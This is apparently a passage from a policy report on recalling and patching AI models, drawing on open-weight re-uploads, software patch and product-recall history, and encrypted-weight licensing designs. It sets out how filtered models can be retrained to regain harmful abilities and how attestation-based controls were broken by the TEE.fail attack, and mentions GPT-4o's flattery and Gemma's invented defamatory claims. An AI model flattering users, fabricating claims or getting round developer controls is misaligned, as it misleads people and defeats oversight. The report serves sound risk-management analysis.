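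Longpre and colleagues ranked models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by downloads. Two entries whose names match the re-uploads came second and fifth, with 2.4% and 1.1% of the total. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which came first with 2.8%. The original model dates from 2022 and counted as new only because people had just uploaded it again. Automated software may account for many of these downloads, but it too was downloading from the new address.

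Users who hit the dead link could get help quickly. In July 2025, aki0327 asked for access to the missing page in a Hugging Face forum thread titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Another user pointed to the community copy.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that a developer can make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Stable Diffusion 1.5 seems to have become obsolete slowly at best, though Comfy-Org describes it as several major generations behind. This is probably partly because hobbyists had built large collections of artistic styles for Stable Diffusion models, and an add-on made for one version may not work on the next.

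### Two partial withdrawals in 2025

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long, realistic recordings with up to four speakers, in late August 2025. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company removed the code on 5 September because people had used it in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose. The largest version of the weights disappeared too, but a user had saved it the day before, according to *vibevoice-models*, a collection of mirrors. A community backup, *VibeVoice* (2025), dates both the removal and the copy to 4 September. On either account, the copy was online within about a day of the removal.

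The withdrawal was also incomplete, since Microsoft left up the weights of a smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*. In August 2026 people could still get the largest version in a converted form, *VibeVoice-7B-hf*. According to the mirror collection, all the copies keep the spoken notice that AI made the recording and the inaudible watermark, both of which Microsoft had built into the weights. Unlike a separate filter, a safeguard inside the weights is copied with them, although anyone can cut a spoken notice out of a recording.

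In autumn 2025, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented defamatory claims about her, Google removed it from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model without installing it. This closed only one way of reaching Gemma. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from the senator's office, objects that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. Google answered, in VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, that it had made Gemma for developers and researchers and never meant consumers to use it for factual questions. Removing Gemma from the website was a reasonable response to that misuse, since casual visitors are the people most likely to believe an invented claim, but it did not protect consumers who used Gemma through other developers' apps.

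### Would orders to hosts work better?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* holds that open-weight models spread irreversibly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models come with "no undo button." MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, draws a different conclusion. He opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to outlaw any that fail a safety assessment. He argues that US law can reach both the sites where people get weights, such as Hugging Face, and the clouds where they run them, such as Amazon's. In his view, a ban would push a dangerous model underground, and most companies and users would stop using it.

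Both claims can be true, because withdrawing a model can reduce most of its use without eliminating every copy. The UK AI Security Institute, which holds that nobody can roll back a release, accepts that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread.

For ordinary users of American websites, the evidence favours MacCarthy. About half of all downloads on Hugging Face are of just 2,875 of its 1.88 million models. If downloads of withdrawn models are similarly concentrated, a few pages serve most of the demand for each model. An order to delete Stable Diffusion's community mirror would break every program that fetches the model from there, and people who ask for the model on the forum might no longer get a working link.

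The host would have to keep looking for copies, though. It can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, but any change to the file changes the hash. Comfy-Org's page offers both the original Stable Diffusion file and a converted one, so a search for the original's hash would find only the original. Researchers have developed ways to recognise related models from their weights, but a determined person can get around them, and sites like Hugging Face already struggle to find models that break their rules.

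An order would also have to cover more than one host. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that imitate real people, which some people had used to make sexual images without consent. Users then moved over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. An order to both sites might have kept the models off at least those two.

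Orders to cloud companies would probably matter more for larger models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, which a laptop can run. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion weights and takes up about 500 GB even at 4 bits per weight. Few people own hardware that can run it, so most users would have to rent the hardware or buy access from a company that runs the model. A cloud company could easily stop selling access to the model, but it would have more trouble noticing a customer running it privately on rented chips.

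A determined user who already has Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a home computer would still have it after a withdrawal order. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. An order could still hinder newcomers who hadn't saved a copy. MacCarthy compares his proposal with bans on guns and on child abuse images. The second comparison is closer, because police can confiscate a gun but a file can be in thousands of places at once. Laws against abuse images have made them hard to find by accident but haven't eliminated them, and an order against a model could achieve roughly the same at best.

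MacCarthy acknowledges that foreign hosts are the weakest part of the plan. *stable-diffusion-v1-5@fastdeploy*, a page from the Chinese software library PaddleNLP, links to Stable Diffusion files on Baidu's servers, which an order to Hugging Face would not reach. Chinese developers' models also accounted for a larger share of recent downloads than American ones (17.1% against 15.8%), and those developers can publish on Chinese sites. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors would download the weights abroad. This seems right about anyone willing to spend an afternoon searching, but many casual misusers would probably give up. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, which would have to agree that the particular model was dangerous.

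US authorities would probably need a new law to order the removal of open weights, since export rules generally exclude published weights. Before Congress wrote one, Hugging Face could supply better evidence of the effects of removal. It could use its download records to measure how much total downloads fell after it removed every copy of a model it could find, and how quickly new copies appeared.

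### Prevention before release

If a developer can't recall a model, the best time to deal with a fault is before publishing the weights. One method is staged access, in which the developer first offers the model on its own servers, then perhaps gives the weights to selected testers, and publishes them only if nothing alarming turns up. Until publication, the developer can still patch or withdraw the model. Özcan and colleagues propose making each increase in openness depend on evidence that the developer can manage the risks.

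A developer can also require people to accept conditions or share their details before downloading. Models with such requirements, including Meta's Llama series, account for over 3.6% of Hugging Face downloads. If the developer collected details, it could tell those people about a patch, but not people who downloaded the model from a mirror. Conditions alone are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence banned it.

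Staged access works best for faults that appear quickly. A few days of hosted use would have given Microsoft time to notice WizardLM-2's missing test. The problem with Stable Diffusion's training data came to light more than a year after release, and few developers would wait that long to release weights.

Another method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this against retraining meant to bring out harmful abilities. The UK institute reported that filtering was over ten times more effective than defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. This is probably because a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning, while a model that has unlearned it only has to recover what it knew. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing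 power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in a prompt, such as a scientific paper on biological threats. Even if a model resists thousands of steps of retraining, an attacker might overcome that resistance in minutes for tens of dollars. Filtering has worked well for whole fields of science but less well for narrow topics or general habits such as toxic language, and one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss had no useful effect.

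Hacking is particularly hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit such abilities. Even if filtering clearly lowers a new model's test score, the model could still be far better at hacking than its predecessor. In a hypothetical example, the previous model scores 30% on a hacking test, and the new model scores 90% without filtering and 80% with it. Filtering removes only 10 of the 60 points that the new model would have gained.

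The 80% would also apply only to the model as the developer released it. Once the weights were public, anyone could retrain the model on the kind of material the developer had left out. To judge how much safety the filtering added, researchers would need to retrain the model as an attacker might and measure the time and money needed to return it to 90%.

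## How fully software patches and product recalls reach users

Software companies, carmakers and product regulators have measured how fully their fixes reach users, which gives some idea of what to expect for AI models. In business software, about two-thirds of copies get an urgent fix within a month, and about a tenth still lack it after a year. Fixes reach a much larger share of products when the maker controls them, and a much smaller share when it doesn't know who has them.

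### How long organisations take now

The newest large dataset comes from Qualys, a US company whose software looks for security flaws on its customers' machines. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* covers more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. Each record describes one flaw on one machine. All the flaws appear in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have already used, so organisations have strong reason to fix them quickly.

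In 2025, 35% of these flaws were still open 28 days after CISA listed them and 9% were open after a year, up from 27% and 5% in 2024. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes the increase to volume. The number of records grew by 78% in a year, while the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated patching and concludes that companies need more of it. That commercial interest is no reason to doubt the counts, but Qualys customers already pay for help finding flaws, so other organisations may well be slower.

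Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which is based partly on Qualys's data, gives worse figures. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the organisations studied had fully fixed only 26% of the catalog's flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. The two sets of figures are compatible if, as the wording suggests, Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has dealt with it on every machine. A company with 1,000 laptops might patch 990 of them in a week and then spend a month looking for the other ten. Qualys's measure is closer to coverage as defined in the opening section, but Verizon's matters more if a single forgotten copy of a model could do serious harm.

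Companies that manage other companies' computers seem to be among the slowest to install patches. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, commissioned telephone interviews with 1,080 organisations in all 27 member states between May and August 2025. Professional Security reports that 28% said they took more than three months to patch critical flaws. Among IT service managers the share was 45%, according to ENISA's *NIS Investments 2025* (2026). These are respondents' own estimates, and taking part was voluntary. The result is still worrying for AI, because a hospital that runs a model on its own machines may rely on such a contractor to install the developer's fix.

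Government deadlines have a mixed record. In April 2024 CISA gave US federal civilian agencies seven days to fix a flaw in Cisco's network equipment. Tenable, a security company, found that the government sector took 116 days on average, which still made it one of the three fastest sectors. Tenable's government category may include state and local bodies that the deadline didn't bind. In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced its rules with a directive that lets agencies delay low-risk fixes so they can make the dangerous ones sooner. The shortest deadline is three days, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*. The deadline depends on whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. An AI developer could sort jailbreaks by similar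 criteria.

*Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* (2026), a British government press release, describes a service that scans the systems of 6,000 public bodies, tells them about any flaws it finds, and follows each flaw until someone fixes it. The 84% applies only to flaws in the system that translates website names into addresses, where the median fix time fell from 50 days to 8. For other flaws, it fell 40%, from 53 days to 32. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since there was no comparison group, but reminders with clear instructions are inexpensive to send.

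Good comparisons between countries are scarce. Bitsight's *Race to KEV Remediation* found that 30.2% of British organisations had a flaw known to have been exploited and visible from the internet at some point in 2023, compared with 35.3% worldwide. These figures measure how many organisations had such a flaw and give little indication of how quickly they fixed it. In these data, differences between sectors look larger than the difference between Britain and the world.

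### Heartbleed: measuring a patch from outside

Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt connections. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) tracked patching by sending servers a malformed message that vulnerable servers would answer and patched ones would ignore, without taking any private data. The paper estimates that a bug made its scanner miss between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers.

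The busiest websites patched the Heartbleed bug quickly, and only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable after 22 hours. Among the million most popular sites, Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of those using encryption were vulnerable at the start. That share was 11.5% two days after the announcement and 3.1% almost two months later, with nearly all of that drop in the first two weeks. So roughly 6% to 13% of the affected sites still hadn't patched after almost two months, despite worldwide news coverage.

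Two days after the announcement, ten networks, nearly all belonging to web-hosting or cloud companies, contained 57% of the vulnerable servers. When some of them patched in late April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% within a day. The few groups that repackage open-weight models could have a similarly large effect.

Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers randomly divided the contacts for about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable into two groups and emailed one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, against 26.8% of the group still waiting for its email. An operator had to repair only one server to count as having begun. Because the groups were random, the experiment is better evidence than the British figures that direct warnings work. In a small follow-up survey, all 17 operators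 who replied had already known about Heartbleed. They mostly explained that they didn't control the servers in question or had missed them in their own checks, so a list of their vulnerable machines helped them in a way that another press release wouldn't have.

The experiment left out printers, cameras and other devices that used OpenSSL, because their owners probably couldn't install a fix. These devices made up 56% of the vulnerable machines found in late April.

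Many operators who installed the patch didn't finish securing their servers. Attackers might have stolen a server's encryption key before the patch, so its operator also needed to create a new key and replace the certificate that identifies the site. Within a month, 73% of the servers that had been vulnerable on 9 April had the patch, but only 10% of the vulnerable sites had replaced their certificates, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. A company that patches a jailbroken model may similarly need to take further steps, such as checking what an AI agent did before the patch or replacing passwords the agent could see.

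### Old copies on personal computers

Outsiders can send a test message to a web server but not to a program on someone's laptop, so *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used reports from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows computers. The paper tracked 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs from 2008 to 2012 and recorded when each computer first received a corrected version. Some computers dropped out of the data before anyone patched them, so the paper used survival analysis, a method from medicine that includes each patient's record up to the day they leave a study.

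Patches for Google's Chrome browser, which had updated itself since its first version, took a median of 15 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers. Patches for Microsoft Word took 79 days, and those for Adobe Reader took 188. No patch for Wireshark, a tool for network specialists that users had to update by hand, reached half. Programs that changed their update method showed the same difference. Adobe Reader's median was 62 days for versions that updated silently and 97 days for versions that needed the user's help.

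Nappa and colleagues found that even Chrome took 246 days to patch 90% of the computers in their study. Google researchers had earlier found that 97% of Chrome browsers were up to date within 21 days. Both results can be right, because the Google researchers counted only browsers that people were using, while Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that people had installed and forgotten. If an AI model's patch coverage is measured by use, it can likewise look excellent while many old copies remain on disks, where a thief or a curious employee could run them.

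"The Attack of the Clones: A Study of the Impact of Shared Code on ..." found 80 flaws in code shared by two programs. Adobe's Flash software, for instance, came both as a browser add-on and inside Adobe Reader, so a user could update one copy and still be vulnerable through the other. Patches for the two programs sharing a flaw came out a median of 11 days apart, and as many as 118. The paper also showed how an attacker could open a malicious file in a program the user had forgotten, even if the one they normally used was up to date. Derivatives of an open-weight model can similarly share a fault.

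These data are old, and browsers now update more reliably. The study is still useful because it compares ten programs on the same computers, which helps separate the effect of automatic updates from that of careful users. Careful users matter too, since half of the computers that seemed to belong to security analysts were patched within 18 days, compared with 45 days for all users.

### A simple curve

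All three sets of measurements have a similar shape, with a quick fall followed by a long tail. A simple formula for it is

share unpatched = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *p* is the share of copies that nobody will ever patch, *t* is the number of days since the fix came out, and *h* is the half-life, the time in which half of the remaining patchable copies get the fix. Suppose *p* is 10% and *h* is 30 days. After 90 days, three half-lives have passed, so

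0.10 + 0.90 × 2^(−90/30) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.125 ≈ 0.21

and about 21% of copies are still unpatched. A half-life of 30 days is on the slow side. Nappa and colleagues cite earlier studies that found 6.3 days for a 2002 flaw in OpenSSL and 20 to 30 days for a wide range of flaws that attackers could reach over a network.

The table compares the curve with the share of known exploited flaws that Qualys found still open.

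| Days after CISA's listing | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 60.0% | 68.1% | 87% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 27.0% | 35.0% | 57% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% | 21% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 11% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10% |

The curve fits 2025 well from the third month but greatly overestimates the share of flaws still open before that. One reason is that organisations had already fixed about 15% of the flaws by the day CISA listed them. Another is that organisations with good tools and few obstacles finish first and leave the slower ones, so no single half-life fits the whole period. If 9% of flaws are never patched, the other open flaws halved about every 18 days between day 7 and day 28, but took about 65 days to halve between day 91 and day 182. The exact size of the tail is also uncertain, because the main part of the same Qualys report gives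 an open share of 12% after 90 days for what it calls critical flaws in the catalog.

The formula is still good enough to show where effort helps. If a developer halves *h* to 15 days, the unpatched share after 90 days falls from 21% to 11%. Going faster than that achieves almost nothing, because most of what remains is the 10% that nobody will patch. Qualys lists the usual reasons that machines stay unpatched: old systems, unclear ownership, machines too important to interrupt, and rules about when staff may make changes. An on-premise AI model in a factory or hospital could have all of these problems. In the opening section's invented example, half of on-premise use had the fix after 30 days. Qualys's 2025 figure of 65% after 28 days suggests that this was a little pessimistic for connected machines, though probably not for air-gapped ones.

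### WannaCry and the race with attackers

Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool that exploited the flaw and was widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, which used the tool to spread between computers, locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

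With the values above, the curve implies that a third of machines would still be unpatched on day 59. WannaCry could spread with far fewer unpatched machines than that, because each infected computer searched for others to infect.

In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in the National Health Service, and the National Audit Office, the government's auditor, estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The NHS's IT body had told trusts in March and again in April to install the patch. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available for free. Some ran older versions, including Windows XP, for which Microsoft published an emergency patch only after the attack began. Hospitals had understandable reasons to wait, since an update can break the software that runs a scanner. They are likely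 to be just as careful about updating an AI model that helps to read the scans.

The announcement of a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. Nappa and colleagues explain that an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the check that the developer added, and construct an input that the old version would accept. For the 54 flaws whose exploits they could date, the median share of vulnerable computers that had the patch when the exploit appeared was at most 14%. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) collects later measurements. In one, covering 3,164 flaws with public attack code, the median time from disclosure to the code's appearance was 2 days, but the mean was 91 days because a few took very long. In another, hackers were using 97 of 138 exploited flaws before a patch existed. An older study of such early attacks found that their volume rose by as much as 100,000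 times after the flaw became public.

### CrowdStrike and the danger of speed

Dumitraș (2015) points to a conflict in updating everyone automatically and at once. An update system has to shorten the time in which attackers can use a flaw, but also limit the risk of breaking whatever else is on the machine.

On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The file referred to a 21st input when the program supplied only 20, and this crashed the computers. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

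Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it. Many of the others crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were running again six days later.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither protection applied to data files of this kind, because they were meant to describe new attacks quickly. In this respect they resemble a retrained safeguard classifier. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these machines and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers, and the other customers would have gone two more hours without a description of one new attack. The smaller outage seems clearly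 worth the delay. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over them.

A bad classifier would be more likely to block ordinary requests than to crash the computer it runs on, which would be rare. A developer that hosts the model could restore the old classifier within minutes. But if hospitals or emergency services depended on the model, blocked requests everywhere at once could do real damage before anyone noticed. A two-hour trial wouldn't catch every such fault, since OpenAI took days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery.

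### Cars and consumer goods

When a carmaker recalls cars in the United States, it must write to the registered owners, whose addresses it gets from state records. It must also report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for six quarters, how many cars it has repaired. None of the AI laws described earlier requires such a count. The congressional auditor GAO found that carmakers repaired about 65% of the vehicles recalled between 2000 and 2008. The repair is free but takes up the owner's time. Owners of older cars are less likely to respond, partly because the cars have changed hands and the letters go to the wrong address.

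Recalls of household products reach a far smaller share of users. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had at home. The first figure is higher because it includes goods in warehouses and shops, which this report counts as withdrawn rather than recalled. The 6% figure probably understates how much of the danger was removed, since many people throw away a broken toy or a cheap heater without telling anyone. When companies could contact every buyer directly, they corrected about half of the products.

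Deleting an open-weight model's page, like removing a recalled product from shops, does not reach the copies people already have. If a developer reported a 65% success rate on that basis, regulators would learn very little about those copies.

### Recalls over the air

A carmaker can now correct some faults by sending software to the car, which US law still calls a recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, didn't do enough to make drivers pay attention. Tesla sent an update that added warnings and checks, and owners didn't have to visit a garage. In January 2024 it recalled about 1.6 million cars in China for a similar fault, also by software. The update could be sent to China in seconds, so the delay of more than three weeks had to do with regulators' procedures and Tesla's decisions.

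Whether the update solved the problem is much less clear. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy after about 20 further crashes in cars that were thought to have received it. The agency noted that owners had to switch part of the remedy on and could easily switch it off. Even if the update reached every car, it may not have fixed the fault, which was about how people behave when a machine does most of the driving. The later crashes don't prove that the recall failed, since some would happen even with a good remedy, but NHTSA was concerned enough to test the updated cars itself.

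Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has even more control because it owns and operates its cars. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 of them because the software sometimes failed to avoid gates and chains across the road. It had finished updating the whole fleet the previous December, about five months before the public heard of the recall. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the company's two recalls in November 2026 didn't yet have a fix. Until a fix is ready, a company with full control of its fleet can still keep its cars off certain roads.

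### Recalled AI medical devices

Hospitals already use hundreds of AI products that regulators can recall. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* looked at 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised, most of which analyse medical images. It linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical testing were recalled more often, which suggests that trials with patients would have caught some of these faults.

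As with cars, the maker of a recalled medical device may correct it where it is, so many of these recalls were probably software updates. The study counted recalls and their causes, but not how many hospitals installed the corrections or how quickly. It also covered narrow products, such as a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, whose mistakes a doctor can find by comparing its answer with the eventual diagnosis. A general chatbot gives many kinds of advice to people who may never find out that it was wrong, so its developer will probably hear about a smaller share of its mistakes.

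### Takata: one fault, many national recalls

The largest car recall in history covered about 100 million airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata, in cars from some twenty manufacturers. The chemical that inflates the airbags breaks down over years of heat and humidity, and can then explode so violently that metal fragments hit the driver. More than 30 people have died worldwide.

Honda's first recall of cars with Takata airbags, in 2008, covered about 4,000 cars in the United States. In 2014 carmakers recalled more, but only in the hottest and most humid American states and territories, and in 2015 NHTSA pressed Takata into a national recall. Starting with the humid states made sense because the risk was highest there and there weren't enough replacement parts, but cars move between states. A developer that patches a model only in the country that complained has the same problem,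 because users travel and use VPNs.

Other countries differed in when they acted and how strictly they enforced repairs. Australia made its airbag recall compulsory in February 2018 and gave manufacturers until the end of 2020 to complete it. Several Australian states refused to register cars with the most dangerous airbags, and manufacturers eventually repaired or otherwise accounted for nearly all of about three million cars. In May 2018, Japan began failing unrepaired high-risk cars at their compulsory inspections. In the United States, where registration rarely depended on the repair, manufacturers replaced more than four-fifths of the inflators, but this took about a decade. France did not tell owners of two Citroën models nationwide to stop driving them until June 2025, after a woman died in Reims.

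Australia's result is the most encouraging in this record because it concerns products that the maker no longer controlled. It depended on a government that could find every car and keep it off the road. Governments have no similar way to find a file of weights on a private computer and stop its use. A regulator could come closer with on-premise customers in licensed professions, for instance by allowing a hospital to use a model only if it proves that it has installed the latest safety patch.

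### How regulators tell each other

Regulators have several ways to warn each other about dangerous products. In the EU, a national authority that acts against a dangerous product enters a description of it, the risk and the measures taken in a database called Safety Gate. Authorities in the other countries then check their own markets and record what they find. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a website that collects recall notices from around the world. Medical-device regulators also have a confidential exchange for warning each other about serious problems before they are ready to go public.

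Since the early 2000s, a manufacturer that recalls a car abroad has had to tell NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, within five working days if it sells substantially similar cars in the United States. Congress passed this rule after Ford replaced Firestone tyres in several other countries before the American recall in 2000. A similar rule would suit AI well, because a developer always knows when it has restricted a model for one government, but other governments may not. It would also have given allied governments formal notice in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for their citizens.

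A shared notice helps only if the authority that receives it can recognise the product. Car recalls identify each vehicle by its serial number. The developer's name and the version should be enough to identify a hosted model, but a file's hash would identify only exact copies of an open-weight model.

### How far the comparison holds

| Precedent | Closest AI channel | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
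| Waymo's fleet | Developer-hosted | Passengers don't build their own products on one version |
| Heartbleed | Cloud partners | Anyone could test a server for the fault |
| Tesla's updates | On-premise, connected | Tesla also designed the machine that runs the software |
| CrowdStrike | Hosted or connected on-premise, with automatic updates | A bad AI patch would rarely block the next one |
| WannaCry's victims; AI medical devices | On-premise, updated by the customer | These faults had a clearer definition |
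| Takata | On-premise, with known customers | Governments could keep cars off the road |
| Consumer goods | Open-weight | Nobody can copy a heater |
| Forgotten copies of Flash | Derivatives of open-weight models | Adobe made both programs |

A list of registered owners is the easiest advantage for an AI developer to reproduce. The developer has accounts for hosted customers and contracts with on-premise ones, which are better than a carmaker's list of old addresses. The Heartbleed experiment suggests that the developer should use those contacts to tell each customer exactly which machines lack the fix. Most open-weight downloads have no list of holders, so the 6% figure for household goods is the more relevant warning for them, though it would be little more than a guess if used as a forecast.

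Central control over updates has the largest effect on how quickly they reach users. It explains why Waymo could update a whole fleet before announcing a recall, while hospitals left a free patch uninstalled for two months. A hosted model is also updated centrally, so it should do at least as well as the best of these precedents, but a faulty update would reach users as quickly as a correction.

Recalled products can't be copied, so the number of Takata inflators could only fall as owners repaired or scrapped their cars. Nappa and colleagues found that patched computers became vulnerable again when someone installed an earlier version of the software. With model weights, the number of faulty copies may even grow. If 210 of 1,000 original copies are still unpatched after 90 days and each holder shares the file with one other person, the number of unpatched copies rises to 420. The curve assumes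 that no one makes new copies, so it shouldn't be applied to an open-weight model without some estimate of how many there will be.

It is also harder to know whether an AI fault is gone. The OpenSSL patch added a check on message length, and a scanner could confirm it with a single request. A jailbreak can have thousands of wordings, and a model that refuses one may accept the next. Tesla's recall is the better guide because the fault was a tendency that the update was meant to reduce. For such faults, a high completion rate shows that customers installed the update, but someone still has to test whether it worked.

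The last difference is whether anyone is trying to defeat the fix. Defective airbags injure people by accident, so each repaired car makes the roads a little safer. But people who misuse a model can switch to an unpatched copy, much as WannaCry scanned for unpatched computers. An open-weight patch may also help attackers find the fault, because anyone can give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare the answers. This is much harder with a hosted model, because outsiders lose access to the old version when the developer replaces it.

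Telling the largest operators first can reduce the problem. Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014 and patched its own servers, and the network companies CloudFlare and Akamai were told privately and installed fixes before the announcement on 7 April. Yahoo and several makers of operating systems weren't told, and Yahoo was among the sites still vulnerable the next day. The developer of an open-weight model could likewise give the main hosting companies and repackagers a few days to prepare before publishing a correction. Each extra company told makes a leak more likely, though, and a leak would make the fault public before everyone else had a patch.

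## Designs for recallable models and the objection to remote control

Waymo can update its whole fleet because it controls every car. Several designs would give an AI developer some of that control over copies of its model on customers' machines. Companies already sell most of the parts these designs need, but no developer has publicly used them to recall a leading model from a customer who objected, so the evidence about the designs comes from prototypes, similar controls on other products, and argument. The designs wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because its developer has given everyone a readable copy of the file.

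### Keeping control of a copy on a customer's machine

The most ambitious design prevents the customer from ever reading the weights. It works in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weight file and sends it to the customer.
2. The customer's server sets up a protected area in its processor and AI chip. Even the server's own administrator can't read the memory there.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Engineers call this attestation.
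4. The developer's key server checks that the hardware is genuine, the software is the approved version and the customer's licence is valid.
5. If so, it sends the key that decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

The developer recalls the model by refusing the next request for a key. A running copy would otherwise keep its key until it restarted, so the approved software also has to delete the key after a set time.

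Nvidia introduced this protection in its H100 chips, and in 2025 Google began selling Gemini for customers' own buildings on Nvidia chips that support it. The protection is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the server. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors. They could then fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. An on-premise customer owns the server and can open it, which an outsider would find hard to do in Google's data centre. The attack also has to succeed only once, because a decrypted weight file runs on any suitable machine without a key. Encryption would probably stop an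 ordinary company from keeping a recalled model, but not a foreign intelligence service.

An air-gapped site can't contact the developer's key server. The developer could install a small key server there that works until a set date, after which someone has to carry in a renewal. This amounts to an expiring licence, which Microsoft already uses for its offline packages.

A longer licence lets a site survive a longer outage, but it also lets a recall take longer. If a copy renews a 30-day licence every night, the site can lose its connection for almost a month without losing the model, but a customer who disconnects on the day of a recall can also keep the model for almost a month. A three-day licence would shorten the recall to three days, but the developer would have only three days to repair a broken renewal server before hospitals began to lose their model. In a similar accident in December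 2018, millions of O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day because a certificate in Ericsson's network software had expired.

A customer can also extend a time-limited licence by setting back the clock on an offline machine. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, described a licence for AI chips that covers a certain amount of work instead of a period of time. If a similar licence for a model covered 600 million words and the site used 20 million a day, it would last 30 days whatever the clock showed. The drawback is that a hospital would use up its licence fastest in an emergency, when it used the model most.

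Signed updates are the most mature of these technologies. The developer signs each new file with a private key, and the customer's machine uses the matching public key to reject files that someone has altered. It can also reject a version older than the one installed. This works offline, since the machine can check a file from a portable drive the same way it checks one sent over the internet. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models.

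A signature proves who sent a file, but not that the file is safe. In 2020 attackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network software before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update. A customer can also ignore a signed update, unless the developer encrypts the model's weights and has the key server give keys only to machines with the latest version. A customer who refuses a patch can then no longer run the model.

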